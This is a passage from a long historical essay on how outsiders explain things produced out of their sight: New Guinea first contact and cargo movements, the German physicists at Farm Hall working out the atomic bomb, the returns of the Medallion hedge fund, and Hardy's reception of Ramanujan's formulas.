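They also tried to find out whether the strangers ate, drank, slept and defecated. Kirupano Eza'e, from Seigu, recalled that the strangers' clothes wrapped them so completely that people thought they had no wastes in them. The strangers used a screened latrine, so one man hid and watched where they went. After the party left, many others inspected the place and concluded, "Their skin might be different, but their shit smells bad like ours."

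This was a good test because people began with something they expected to be true of the strangers, found an observation that could prove it false, and checked the result for themselves. But it showed only that the strangers' bodies worked like other people's. They could still have been dead relatives who had returned in the flesh, since those might need a latrine too. The man who had hidden was still calling them "men from heaven" when he reported back.

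Other guesses were less accurate. Gasowe, from the village of Makiroka, remembered people reasoning that men who covered themselves so thoroughly must be hiding something, probably a penis so long that they wrapped it around their waists. Local myths already featured men like that. People also thought the prospectors kept their wives in their rucksacks. When Dwyer took out his false teeth, everyone ran, and he found this useful for dispersing crowds.

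Nobody recorded when Highlanders changed their minds. The man at the latrine noticed the smell while the strangers were still in camp, so some people had contrary evidence during the first visit. But the Leahys kept entering new valleys, where others presumably had to start from the beginning. According to *Oceanic Encounters*, scholars still debate whether Pacific peoples saw the first Europeans as living humans, divine beings, ancestral spirits or all of these at once. The last possibility fits this case fairly well, since Highlanders called the strangers men from heaven but also noticed that their latrine smelled. As with Cortés and Cook, a divine name doesn't settle what people believed.

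### Goods without factories

Highlanders could tell that steel axes were better than their own because they had felled trees with stone ones. But even those who had decided that Leahy was a man did not know where his axe had come from. People on the coast had faced the same question about European goods for decades. They saw ships unload cloth, tools and tinned food, and Europeans send away raw materials such as dried coconut, but they didn't see anyone make the cloth or the tins.

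In many parts of Melanesia, the islands from New Guinea to Fiji, leaders taught that ancestral spirits helped make these goods, and that the right conduct and ritual would bring a share of them. Outsiders called such movements "cargo cults", after *kago*, the Pidgin word for goods. According to *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018), Melanesians commonly assumed that production of any kind took both human and spiritual effort. People who believed their ancestors helped grow yams had no obvious reason to think that manufactured goods, such as tinned meat, were made without such help.

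Accounts of where the cargo came from varied. In the 1930s a former plantation worker called Mambu prophesied that ancestors inside the volcano on Manam Island were preparing cargo for the faithful, and that the faithful would no longer have to pay the colonial head tax. His followers built sheds near cemeteries to receive the cargo. Elsewhere people said that an ancestor had sailed to America or Australia and learned the secret there, or that Europeans were stealing goods the ancestors had sent to their descendants. The theft explanation fitted rather well with what people could see, since the Europeans around them had plenty of goods they had not made themselves.

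The anthropologist Peter Lawrence, who wrote *Road Belong Cargo* (1964) about the Madang district on the north coast, once asked some villagers what an airstrip was for. "To fly in your cargo and ours," they replied, with embarrassment, in a passage that ZME Science quotes. The cargo they expected included rice, steel tools, tinned meat and a machine for making electric light. They had waited for years without knowing the correct procedure, but now they had a European of their own, who they believed could ask God to send his ancestors and theirs to Sydney with the goods.

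They were right that Lawrence had not made the goods, that somebody far away had, and that they had come through Sydney. They had traced the goods' origin as far back as anyone on the coast could, and inferred the rest from what they knew about yams.

Many of the rituals copied what Europeans visibly did. Around 1920, people at Vailala, on the south coast, held imitation tea parties at tables decorated with flowers. On the island of Tanna, followers of a mysterious figure called John Frum marched, drilled and raised flags. These people did not see most of the labour behind European goods, because it took place in another country. A spectator at a conjuring show also misses most of the labour behind the trick, but could in principle go backstage.

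### What Yali saw in Queensland

Yali, from the village of Sor in Lawrence's district, visited Australia three times and spent many months in Queensland receiving and giving military training, according to Hermann's *Yali (1912–1975)*. He had been a hotel waiter and a colonial policeman, and in the Second World War he served with the Australian coastwatchers, who reported on Japanese movements. After an ambush near Hollandia in 1944, he spent three months walking 120 miles to the Allied lines.

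According to Lawrence, the wide roads, enormous farms and general cleanliness impressed Yali and made him ashamed of conditions at home. After the war he toured the Madang district, promoting a programme that drew a good deal on what he had seen. He wanted larger and tidier villages along straight roads, and he urged people to grow crops for sale and get an education. He also predicted self-government.

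Lawrence thought the visits had changed Yali's idea of a good life much more than his idea of where wealth comes from. Yali couldn't read, and his English was too weak to discuss what he saw, so he made sense of it with what he already knew. In the Queensland Museum he found old religious objects from New Guinea, which Europeans evidently valued, although the missions opposed the religion the objects came from. Later he heard about the theory of evolution. He concluded that some Europeans claimed descent from Adam and Eve and others from a monkey, much as clans at home claimed descent from different animals. He thought this explained why Europeans kept pets and built zoos, and he decided that the missionaries had been dishonest.

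Yali's observations were accurate, and his theory connected several that had puzzled him. The theory was wrong because he could not see the real connections. A visitor can see a road or a field of sugar cane from a truck, but not the wages, loans and prices that link them.

Some of Yali's expectations didn't depend on spirits. Australians had promised New Guineans economic help in return for their support in the war, and he believed them. In 1947 the administration summoned him to Port Moresby, and he expected to receive this help but did not. At a council meeting there, villagers, who had thought electricity was free, asked when they would get it, and officials said they could have it as soon as they could pay for it. Yali went home and, with a new prophet called Gurek, led a revival of the old rituals in the hope of bringing the goods.

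Yali's followers had seen less of Australia than he had. When he repeated the promise of help in his speeches, people thought he had special knowledge about cargo, and a rumour spread that he was a spirit of the dead. Yali was a local man who had served as a village official, so his case shows that people can credit someone with supernatural powers even when he isn't an incomprehensible stranger.

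Hermann gives a different account of the ritual. She agrees that Yali encouraged a revival of traditional religion after the war, but describes his movement then as mainly social and political. She says European observers denounced it as a "cargo cult" because his influence alarmed them. In 1950 a court sent him to prison for deprivation of liberty and incitement to rape. In her account, he let followers who believed in his superhuman powers take over the movement only after his release in 1955, when he was embittered. If she is right, Australia had changed Yali's thinking more than Lawrence allowed, and it was people who had never been there who relied on ritual.

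### Anton Misiyaiyai and the rice

Anton Misiyaiyai, from the inland village of Moseng, never went to Australia, but he saw one kind of production from beginning to end. Lacey (1985), in *To Limlimbur, the "Wanderers"*, retells the story Anton told the researcher B. J. Allen in the 1970s. Before the war, Anton worked on a plantation and as a house servant, and the goods in Europeans' houses and stores amazed him. Then the Japanese army occupied the area and put him in charge of garden workers, and he learned to plant and mill rice. He had eaten rice without knowing what it was, and he said of learning how it was produced, "I thought, ah, the rice we eat, this is the way it is made."

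After the war an employer taught Anton the basics of banking, and he went home to start a business. He told the local patrol officer that he had watched ships bring cargo to the stores, which sold it for money, and that he wanted to try the same. The officer grew angry and refused to help. A more senior official, Niall, questioned Anton for three days. He asked, for example, what Anton would charge for a tin of meat that had cost him four shillings, and Anton said five. Niall gave him a letter of support, which protected him when the patrol officer later threatened him.

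Anton couldn't write either, so illiteracy alone can't account for Yali's conclusions. The more important difference may be that Anton had done the work himself. Rice is also a much easier case than an electric generator, because a few people can grow, mill and sell it. Anton told his story after becoming a director of a producers' co-operative, so he may have remembered understanding more than he did at the time.

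The people who planted rice with him had not had his education. They expected about ten pounds a bag, although the agricultural officer had said two. When the money disappointed them, many complained to the authorities, who took away the hulling machines. McDowell (1988), in *A Note on Cargo Cults and Cultural Constructions of Change*, uses Allen's research to describe a movement that spread rapidly in the same district in 1956, with marching, frenzied dancing and attempts to talk to the dead. Allen was sure this was no coincidence. People had taken up rice because they believed business was the behaviour that brought Europeans wealth and power, and when it didn't work, they tried something else.

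An official who saw villagers planting rice for sale could easily have overestimated how much they understood about markets, because they were copying a procedure that happened to be the right one.

### The trouble with "cargo cult"

Readers outside anthropology mostly know these movements as a joke about people who copy the form of something without its substance. The physicist Richard Feynman popularised that use in a talk on "cargo cult science". *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025) argues that the popular picture is partly fiction and leaves out decades of colonial oppression.

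The term "cargo cult" was an insult from the start. Lindstrom traces it to a 1945 article in the magazine *Pacific Islands Monthly* by Norris Mervyn Bird, a long-time colonial resident who feared that Christian teaching about equality was giving New Guineans a sense of injustice. Anthropologists adopted the term and applied it to earlier events, and one eventually counted 185 such movements.

McDowell argues that cargo cults "do not exist", meaning that observers have cut a few striking features out of ordinary life and labelled them an institution. Officials disagreed about what counted as a cargo cult. Senior administrators thought a movement in the Purari delta was economic development, while patrol officers there thought it was dangerous. On the island of Karavar, the anthropologist Frederick Errington called a movement a cargo cult, while its leaders called it "business".

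The movements were also political. Mambu's followers objected to a tax. Paliau Maloat, who led a large movement on the island of Manus, won a seat in the territory's parliament in 1968. Yali was president of his local council and stood for parliament twice. Jared Diamond built his book *Guns, Germs, and Steel* around Yali's question about why Europeans had so much cargo. Fred Errington and Deborah Gewertz argue in *Pizarro, Millais, Diamond, and Yali* that Diamond misunderstood him. They think Yali was asking about equality, and that New Guineans wanted European goods so that Europeans would have to treat them as worthy exchange partners.

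This convincingly explains why people wanted the goods, but it does not settle where they thought the goods came from. A man can resent how Australians treat him and also believe that his ancestors make tinned meat. Smith (2025), in *The Paliau Movement*, warns against downplaying the movement's religious side. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had treated an outburst of millenarian fervour on Manus in 1947 as an anomaly, but later research by Theodore Schwartz suggests that such hopes were probably essential to Paliau's success as a leader.

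After the critique, this evidence cannot support a general account of how Melanesians think. Many communities in Yali's own district kept out of his movement. The reports from Vailala are also weak because, as *A Text in Its Context* points out, the government anthropologist F. E. Williams was almost the only person who studied the events closely as they happened. Still, particular statements and actions, such as the answer about the airstrip and the sheds by the cemeteries, show that some people thought spirits helped to make the goods and were prepared to act on that belief.

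An anthropologist called Sackett proposed in 1974 that cargo movements tended to arise at a middle distance from colonial centres. People living close to a centre had access to European goods and knew how the colonial system worked, while remote communities did not yet have a grievance. People in between had a grievance but lacked both the goods and the knowledge. Ignorance and anger were present in the same places, so we can't tell from this pattern how much each contributed to the movements.

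### The man and the institution behind him

The Highlanders wanted to know what sort of being Leahy was, and they could find out by watching him, but even years of watching would not have taught them how steel is made. Leahy could hardly have built an aeroplane or a gramophone himself. He had them because he belonged to a society with mines, steelworks, shipping lines and banks, run by many people, each no more remarkable than he was. The Highlanders could see none of this from where they lived.

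For that reason, the discovery that the Europeans were ordinary men made their possessions harder to explain. People might expect a spirit to have wonderful things, but not an ordinary man to have so much more than anyone else. The prophets on the coast said that the goods came from powerful beings whom nobody could see at work. They were wrong about the beings, but they looked for the cause outside the Europeans in front of them, and in that respect they were closer to the truth than colonists who attributed the wealth to the superiority of white people.

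Europeans similarly failed to see the institutions that Highlanders lived by. Yee, drawing on Connolly and Anderson's book, reports that district officers imposed their own law and destroyed an existing system that they largely failed to understand. Highlanders treated kina shells as wealth, which a person accumulated in order to give it away. The prospectors wrecked the economy by flying in planeloads of these shells.

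## Two institutions seen from outside: the atomic bomb project and the Medallion fund

People used to factories and banks can also be astonished by what an institution produces out of their sight. In August 1945, some of Germany's leading nuclear physicists learned that the United States had built an atomic bomb. More recently, finance professors have struggled to explain the profits of Medallion, a secretive American hedge fund. Both groups were experts, so their reactions show how a feat looks to people who know why it should be difficult.

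### Farm Hall, 6 August 1945

The Allies interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, from July 1945 to January 1946. The group included Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics and the most influential scientist in Germany's wartime uranium project. The project's scientists had tried to build a reactor, which they called an "engine", but never got one to sustain a chain reaction.

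British agents recorded the scientists with hidden microphones, and the transcripts became public in 1992. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein explained in The New York Review of Books that year that earlier German testimony dated from well after the events and could have been self-serving. The transcripts have gaps, because the agents transcribed and translated only what seemed useful to intelligence, but they record what the scientists said within hours of hearing the news.

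The scientists believed they were ahead of the Allies. In May the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, an old friend of Heisenberg's who was interrogating him for the Americans, had told him that the United States had not tried to build a nuclear explosive. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, think this made the news harder to believe.

Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the British officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Hahn felt personally responsible for the deaths, and needed a good deal of alcohol before he could go down and tell the others. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) reproduces much of the conversation that followed. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium". It hadn't, so he decided the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. He suggested that some American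 dilettante had bluffed the authorities, and later that it might be a new chemical explosive. Hahn teased him that the Germans were second-raters, but was willing to bet that it was a bluff.

Heisenberg had better reasons for doubt than a layman. He knew that a bomb needed nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, and Hahn recalled that in 1939 the Americans had separated only a fraction of a milligram.

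They had not predicted the bomb either. Hahn had thought it would take another twenty years. In the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from the online German history archive GHDI, Heisenberg says that when someone asked him about a year earlier whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, he answered "no" with complete conviction. The day after making that remark, he said that in July 1944 he had told an SS official an American bomb was absolutely possible. He may have given two people different answers, but the second memory is more flattering, and hindsight bias may have helped produce it.

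### Working out how the Americans did it

At nine o'clock the scientists heard the official announcement and accepted that the bomb was real. Almost at once they started guessing how it had been made. The chemist Paul Harteck suggested mass spectrographs, instruments that use electric and magnetic fields to sort atoms by weight. He said a hundred thousand of them would be enough if each produced a milligram of uranium-235 a day. Together they would produce about 36 kilograms a year. The physicist Karl Wirtz favoured diffusion, which relies on lighter molecules moving slightly faster.

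The Americans had used both methods, though with far larger machines than Harteck's. At dinner, von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague, had said that some people at home always regarded the idea as "a conjuring trick", but by the end of the evening the physicists at Farm Hall were treating it as a problem in industrial chemistry.

The German scientists mostly attributed the American success to scale. Wirtz said Germany had one man working on isotope separation, while the Americans might have had ten thousand. Horst Korsching credited cooperation, and said in Germany each scientist had called the others unimportant. Heisenberg said he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men.

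These guesses were about right, partly because the news had supplied some of the figures. President Truman's statement that day put the cost of the American programme, the Manhattan Project, at $2 billion. The project had employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction, and more than 65,000 were still running the plants. The physicists could imagine factories they had not seen, unlike the New Guinea villagers who wondered where tinned meat came from.

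The Germans still missed the half of the project that made plutonium. They knew in theory that a reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Enrico Fermi's team had run a reactor in Chicago in 1942, but on 7 August von Weizsäcker inferred from the newspapers that the Allies didn't have a working one. Heisenberg saw "a possibility of making money" from the supposed German lead. Two days later, the Americans dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

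### How much uranium does a bomb need?

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and each of these can split another nucleus unless it escapes through the surface first. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which the neutrons produced balance those lost, and above it the chain reaction grows.

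This quantity largely determines whether a bomb is practical. At Harteck's imagined 100 grams a day, 20 kilograms would take less than seven months to produce, while a ton would take 27 years.

On the evening of 6 August, Hahn asked Heisenberg why he used to say that a bomb needed 50 kilograms and now said two tons. Heisenberg replied that he wouldn't like to commit himself, and said it might be 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms. Later, alone with Hahn, he admitted that he had "never worked it out", then tried to do so on the spot.

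He began with one neutron that produces two, which produce four, and so on. After 80 generations there are 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. He assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions and then goes off in a random direction. After *n* random steps, its typical distance from the start is √*n* times the length of a step:

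6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

He took this as the radius of the bomb and said it would weigh "about a ton". Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a uranium sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry.

Heisenberg's larger mistake was in his reasoning. He had made the sphere big enough for a typical neutron and its descendants to stay inside for all 80 generations, but a bomb can work even if many neutrons escape. If each fission releases two neutrons and 40% of them escape, the remaining 1.2 per fission still multiply, reaching 10²⁴ after about 300 generations instead of 80. Each generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the extra generations add about two millionths of a second.

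On 14 August Heisenberg gave his fellow internees a lecture with a proper calculation. He now asked how the density of neutrons, *n*, changes with time:

∂*n*/∂*t* = *D*∇²*n* + *νn*

The first term on the right describes neutrons spreading out, at a rate that depends on *D*, and the second describes them multiplying at a rate *ν*. In a small sphere, neutrons escape faster than they multiply and the reaction dies out. In a large one they multiply faster. The changeover comes at a radius of

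*R* = (π/2) × √(*D*/*ν*)

This formula applies when a thick layer of heavy material, called a tamper, surrounds the uranium and scatters some neutrons back. Heisenberg calculated a radius of 6.2 centimetres, or about 19 kilograms of uranium. His estimate of the uranium required had fallen by a factor of more than 600 in eight days, if we correct his arithmetic for the 54-centimetre sphere.

*Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) concludes that he had independently reproduced, as closely as his data allowed, the calculation in the Los Alamos Primer, the 1943 lectures that introduced new American staff to bomb physics.

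| Estimate | Radius | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls in Britain, 1940 | 2.1 cm | under 1 kg |
| Report to the German army, 1942 | not given | 10–100 kg (or plutonium) |
| Heisenberg to Hahn, 6 August 1945 | 54 cm | "about a ton" (really 13) |
| Heisenberg's lecture, 14 August 1945 | 6.2 cm, with a tamper | about 19 kg |
| Modern calculation | just over 8 cm, no tamper | about 46 kg |

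The British began with a bad estimate too. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, assumed that fast neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than they do. They used a value of 10 barns, the unit physicists use to measure how likely such a split is, while *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* uses a modern value of 1.235. Their error made a bomb look much easier to build than it was, which gave the Allies a reason to start work on one.

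After Heisenberg's lecture, the ten scientists still could not build a bomb. They had no separated uranium and, according to Bernstein and Cassidy, had left all the really hard problems untouched. The Soviet Union, however, tested a bomb in four years, with help from spies. On the night of 6 August, Wirtz and von Weizsäcker had thought the Russians would need at least ten years to copy the Americans.

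### What Heisenberg already knew

If Heisenberg had already done the calculation during the war, his lecture is much weaker evidence of how quickly an expert can reconstruct a rival's achievement. Historians and physicists have argued for decades about whether he had, and McCauley (2024) says in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer* that the disagreement continues.

Hans Bethe, Kac's example of an ordinary genius, led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In *The German Uranium Project*, Bethe (2000) argued that Heisenberg did not know in 1945 how to calculate the critical mass, and so could not have been working on a bomb. In a passage quoted in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Bethe added that Heisenberg could have derived it if he had tried. Bernstein and Cassidy also find no convincing evidence of an earlier calculation, and call it absurd to suppose that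 Heisenberg understood more than he told Hahn.

Meyer and Schwarz do suppose this. The 1942 army report put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kilograms, and they think Heisenberg was responsible for that figure. Hahn remembered Heisenberg telling him 50 kilograms, and the inventor Manfred von Ardenne remembered both Hahn and Heisenberg saying "a few kilograms". Heisenberg's 1939 report on reactors contained a formula for a critical radius that he could have adapted to a bomb, though Meyer and Schwarz admit there is no hard evidence that he did.

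They have more trouble explaining why he talked about tons. They suggest that he wanted to give Hahn, a chemist, a simple picture, and that he was hiding German knowledge from possible eavesdroppers so that he could bargain with it later. But in July he had laughed at the idea of microphones at Farm Hall, saying that the British were too old-fashioned for such methods. And if he was worried about eavesdroppers on the 6th, it is odd that he gave the correct theory to a roomful of people in the same house on the 14th.

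Heisenberg probably knew a rough figure during the war without having derived it, and on the evening of 6 August he improvised a derivation that went wrong. This would explain both Hahn's memory and Heisenberg's admission that he had never worked it out. Gottstein (2016), who worked under Heisenberg after the war, takes a similar view in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*. He says Heisenberg had refrained from calculating a precise value because a bomb seemed out of reach in wartime, and was relieved not to have to choose whether to build one.

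He also had a lot of help in August 1945. He had worked on uranium for more than five years, and the Americans had just shown that a bomb was possible. Even before the nine o'clock broadcast, he had said that if they had used uranium-235, "then we should be able to work it out properly".

Some of the scientists soon explained the American success differently, saying that the Germans hadn't wanted a bomb. Von Weizsäcker said that evening that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win the war. Hahn replied, "I don't believe that". The physicist Max von Laue, also at Farm Hall, wrote in 1959 that his colleagues had developed this "version" at the table, that von Weizsäcker had led the discussion, and that he had heard no one mention an ethical point of view. Von Weizsäcker had also told the army in 1940 that a reactor might produce a new explosive. A reader's letter in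 Physics Today defended him, saying that Kurt Diebner, another of the ten, had confirmed his account in about 1955.

Whatever their motives during the war, this explanation was convenient for scientists who had just learned how far behind they were, because if their rivals had succeeded by having different morals, they didn't have to ask whether those rivals were better at the job.

### Medallion's returns

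The mathematician Jim Simons, a former code breaker, founded the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, which has run the Medallion fund since 1988. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman published the fund's results in his 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Medallion's annual returns from 1988 to 2018 averaged 66.1% before fees and 39.1% after. In 2008, during the financial crisis, it made 152% before fees. Its worst year was 1989, when it broke even.

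Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote about these figures in a paper called "Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?" He told Institutional Investor that he had read thousands of papers on investment performance and had "never seen anything like it" (*Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*). He calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have become $398.7 million by the end of 2018, a compound return of 63.3% a year (quoted in PWL Capital, 2020).

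Many finance experts think this shouldn't happen, because if a pattern in past prices made money reliably, other traders would find it and trade on it until the profit disappeared. Institutional Investor's *The Medallion Fund Skepticism and a Failure to Comprehend* traces the belief that fund managers can't consistently beat a passive investment to a 1968 study of 115 mutual funds, and compares it to scripture. Medallion looked like magic in a fairly strict sense, because outsiders couldn't say how it made its money and its results contradicted what they thought possible.

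Part of the astonishment at Medallion's record comes from the arithmetic of compounding. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, calculate that the fund's original $20 million, compounding at 63.2% a year, would have become $78 trillion by the end of 2018. Its actual trading profits over those years were about $104 billion. The figures differ because Medallion limited its size, to about $5 billion for most of the 2000s and about $10 billion after that, and didn't reinvest all its profits.

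Guo and Liu illustrate this with a fund that starts each year with $100 and earns 50%. After two years the owner has $200, the original $100 plus two profits of $50. With reinvestment the total would be $225. The fund earned 50% each year, but the owner's money grew by only 41.4% a year. Using the same approach, they estimate Medallion's compound return at 31.8% before fees.

Their figure understates what investors could have earned, because it leaves out anything they could have made on profits after taking them out of the fund. The 66% is a fair measure of how well Medallion did each year with the money it had. But nobody could have turned $100 into $398.7 million by leaving it in the fund, because the fund kept paying out its profits.

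Luck can't account for what remains. A fund with an even chance of making money each year would be profitable 30 years in a row about once in a billion attempts, so such a record would be very unlikely even among thousands of hedge funds.

### Right 50.75% of the time

Outsiders know the general form of Medallion's method. According to a passage from Zuckerman's book in Novel Investor's *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman* (2021), the staff looked for unusual patterns in past prices. They then checked that each one was statistically significant and consistent over time, and asked whether it had a reasonable explanation. Zuckerman, quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, finds the returns less puzzling than Cornell does. He credits, among other things, cheap borrowing, talented staff, better data and a willingness to limit the fund's size.

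Robert Mercer, a senior executive at Renaissance, reportedly told a friend, "We're right 50.75 percent of the time", and added that you can make billions that way. If we treat each trade as an even bet of one unit, the average gain is

0.5075 × 1 − 0.4925 × 1 = 0.015 units

That is hardly noticeable in a single bet, where the standard deviation, a measure of how much results typically vary, is almost exactly 1. But over *n* independent bets, the average total gain is 0.015*n*, while the standard deviation of the total is only about √*n*.

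| Bets | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 10 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 150 | 100 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 | practically certain |

After 100 bets, whether the bettor is ahead or behind is close to a coin toss, with an 8% chance of breaking even. After a million, the bettor would lose money only if the result fell 15 standard deviations below the average. An observer who watched a hundred of these bets would see nothing impressive, and even the bettor couldn't say which ones would win. Yet both could confidently predict the result of the full million, much as Deep Blue's opponent could predict the result of the game but not the moves.

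A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2014 that Renaissance made between 26 and 39 million trades a year, many lasting only seconds. The number of trades is therefore realistic, but real trades differ from these bets in several ways.

Trades don't all win or lose the same amount. If the average loss were 4% bigger than the average win, someone who was right 50.75% of the time would lose money. Trading also costs money, and a large order moves the price against the trader, so a fund with such a small edge can lose it by growing too big.

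The most dangerous assumption is that the bets are independent. Many trades can go wrong together, for example when frightened investors sell everything at once. If every pair among the million bets had a correlation of 0.001, the average gain would still be 15,000, but the standard deviation would rise from 1,000 to about 31,600, and the chance of losing money would be nearly one in three. Nick Patterson, who worked at Renaissance, said that Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, mistakenly believed its models were the truth. Renaissance, he said, thought its own models captured only "some aspects of reality".

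Mercer's figure may also have been a casual remark, and nobody outside the firm can check it. It can't by itself explain the size of Medallion's returns, which also depend on how much the fund gains on each trade and how much it borrows. But it shows that a nearly unbroken record of success doesn't require anyone to be right nearly all the time.

### Why one secret lasted longer than the other

The Manhattan Project had been secret too, yet Heisenberg worked out the central principle of its bomb about a week after hearing of it. Uranium-235 behaves the same way in England as in New Mexico, so anyone with the right training can calculate its critical mass. Heisenberg also knew from the news of Hiroshima that this mass had to be small enough for an aeroplane to carry.

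Price patterns are much harder to reconstruct. Rivals have no general theory to predict which small regularity in last year's prices will continue this year, and they can't work out where to look just from knowing that Medallion succeeded. Renaissance also has a stronger reason to keep its secret after succeeding, because a pattern stops being profitable once enough people trade on it. PWL Capital says the firm's employees are legally bound to secrecy.

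So the finance professors' failure to understand Medallion is not good evidence that its staff can think thoughts that other experts can't. Like the audience at a magic show, the professors might understand everything if someone explained it. Renaissance had only about 300 employees, and looking for patterns, testing them and making many small bets are ordinary activities in finance. Outsiders don't have the list of patterns, and they can't tell whether the staff know why every pattern on it works.

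## Ramanujan, von Neumann and Feynman in the eyes of their colleagues

Finance professors can only study Renaissance from outside, but a great scientist's colleagues know the subject, can watch the person work for years, and can ask questions. Even so, colleagues of the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and John von Neumann and the physicist Richard Feynman sometimes described them as if they were not quite human.

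### A letter from Madras

In January 1913 G. H. Hardy, a leading Cambridge mathematician, received several pages of formulas without proofs from Ramanujan, a 25-year-old clerk at the Madras Port Trust. Ramanujan wrote that he had no university education and that local mathematicians could not understand him in his "higher flights".

Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, tried to reconstruct his first reaction, using 15 formulas that he thought representative.

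| What Hardy made of them | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Familiar, or already in print | 4 |
| Provable, with more trouble than he expected | 2 |
| Much harder than they look | 3 |
| On a different level, "difficult and deep" | 4 |
| Wrong or misleading | 2 |

Three of the four deepest defeated him completely. One of them is

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = [√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2] × e^(2π/5)

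The left side is a continued fraction, in which each denominator contains another fraction, without end. Anyone with a calculator can find that both sides come to 0.998136. That makes the formula believable but gives no hint of why it involves the number five.

Hardy gave a different reason for believing such formulas, which was that nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He had at first suspected a fraud, according to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics. In a version of the story from IMSc, a mathematics institute in Chennai, he asked himself whether a fraud of genius was more likely than an unknown Indian mathematician of genius. He and his collaborator J. E. Littlewood went through the pages after dinner and decided before midnight that Ramanujan was a mathematician of genius. Hardy reasoned that great mathematicians are more common than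 swindlers of such skill.

This was a good argument about the man but a weaker one about the formulas, as one of the two bad ones shows. It concerns the series for 1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …), which begins 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴. Ramanujan stated that the coefficient of xⁿ is the whole number nearest to

(1/4n) × [cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n)]

The rule works for every n from 1 to 19. At n = 20 the expression equals 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the true coefficient is 7,336. Ramanujan relied heavily on numerical examples, and somebody who tried the first dozen would have had no reason to doubt the rule. The mistake led to all his joint work with Hardy on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum.

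Hardy was also looking back after 23 years. At least two of the 15 formulas, including one that defeated him, come from a second letter that Ramanujan wrote six weeks after the first. In it, Ramanujan asked Hardy to verify his results and, if they held up, to grant that there might be some truth in his methods. He also wrote that under his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12, and that he expected Hardy to direct him to the lunatic asylum for saying so. Hardy could make sense of the equation, which looks absurd to most people, because he knew that mathematicians have consistent ways of assigning values to sums that grow without limit.

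### The goddess and the textbook

Ramanujan's Indian biographers, who knew him well, reported that he said Namagiri, the goddess of Namakkal, inspired him with his formulas in dreams. He often got out of bed, wrote down results and quickly verified them, though he could not always prove them.

Hardy rejected this and insisted that Ramanujan was no mystic. He thought enough about Ramanujan was hard to understand without anyone inventing more. He argued that a strict Brahmin had every reason to profess belief to his family and friends, so when Ramanujan told Hardy that all religions seemed to him more or less equally true, he probably meant it. But Ramanujan also had reasons to be agreeable to the Englishman who had brought him to Cambridge, and a person with no settled doctrine can still feel that an idea came from somewhere else. Hardy admitted that he liked Ramanujan enough to "wish to be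 a rationalist about him".

In his Royal Society obituary of Ramanujan, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, Hardy wrote that Ramanujan reached his results by a mixture of argument, intuition and induction, and was "entirely unable to give any coherent account" of it. But in the 1936 lecture that opens his book, Hardy said Ramanujan was quite able and willing to give straight answers. Hardy saw him almost every day and could have tested this by asking how he found his results, but he hardly ever did, because Ramanujan was usually showing him half a dozen new theorems.

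Some of the mystery comes from how Ramanujan learned to write mathematics. As a teenager he borrowed George Carr's *Synopsis*, an exam coach's summary of 6,165 theorems with very sketchy proofs. He set out to establish the theorems for himself, and his own notebooks also list results with practically no proofs, so readers don't see the considerable work behind them. Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best research in India was rediscovery, which was impressive for someone with so few books but also means that other people had reached the same results by ordinary methods.

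Hardy believed that all mathematicians think in fundamentally the same way. Even Ramanujan's arithmetic was not abnormal. Ramanujan and Percy MacMahon, another mathematician, separately calculated most of a long table of partitions, and MacMahon was generally slightly quicker and more accurate. But Hardy had never met Ramanujan's equal in handling algebraic formulas and infinite series.

Ramanujan's errors about prime numbers also help show what his gift was. He told Hardy that he had an expression for the number of primes below any given number, with negligible error. The main term was right, but the error was far larger than he thought. The finer corrections depend on the theory of functions of a complex variable, about which he knew almost nothing. Checking examples can also mislead. A standard estimate called li(*x*) had been too high in every case anyone had counted, up to a billion,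 yet Littlewood proved in 1912 that it must sometimes be too low. Ramanujan attached the greatest importance to his results on primes and did not sense that they were wrong.

### The taxi with a dull number

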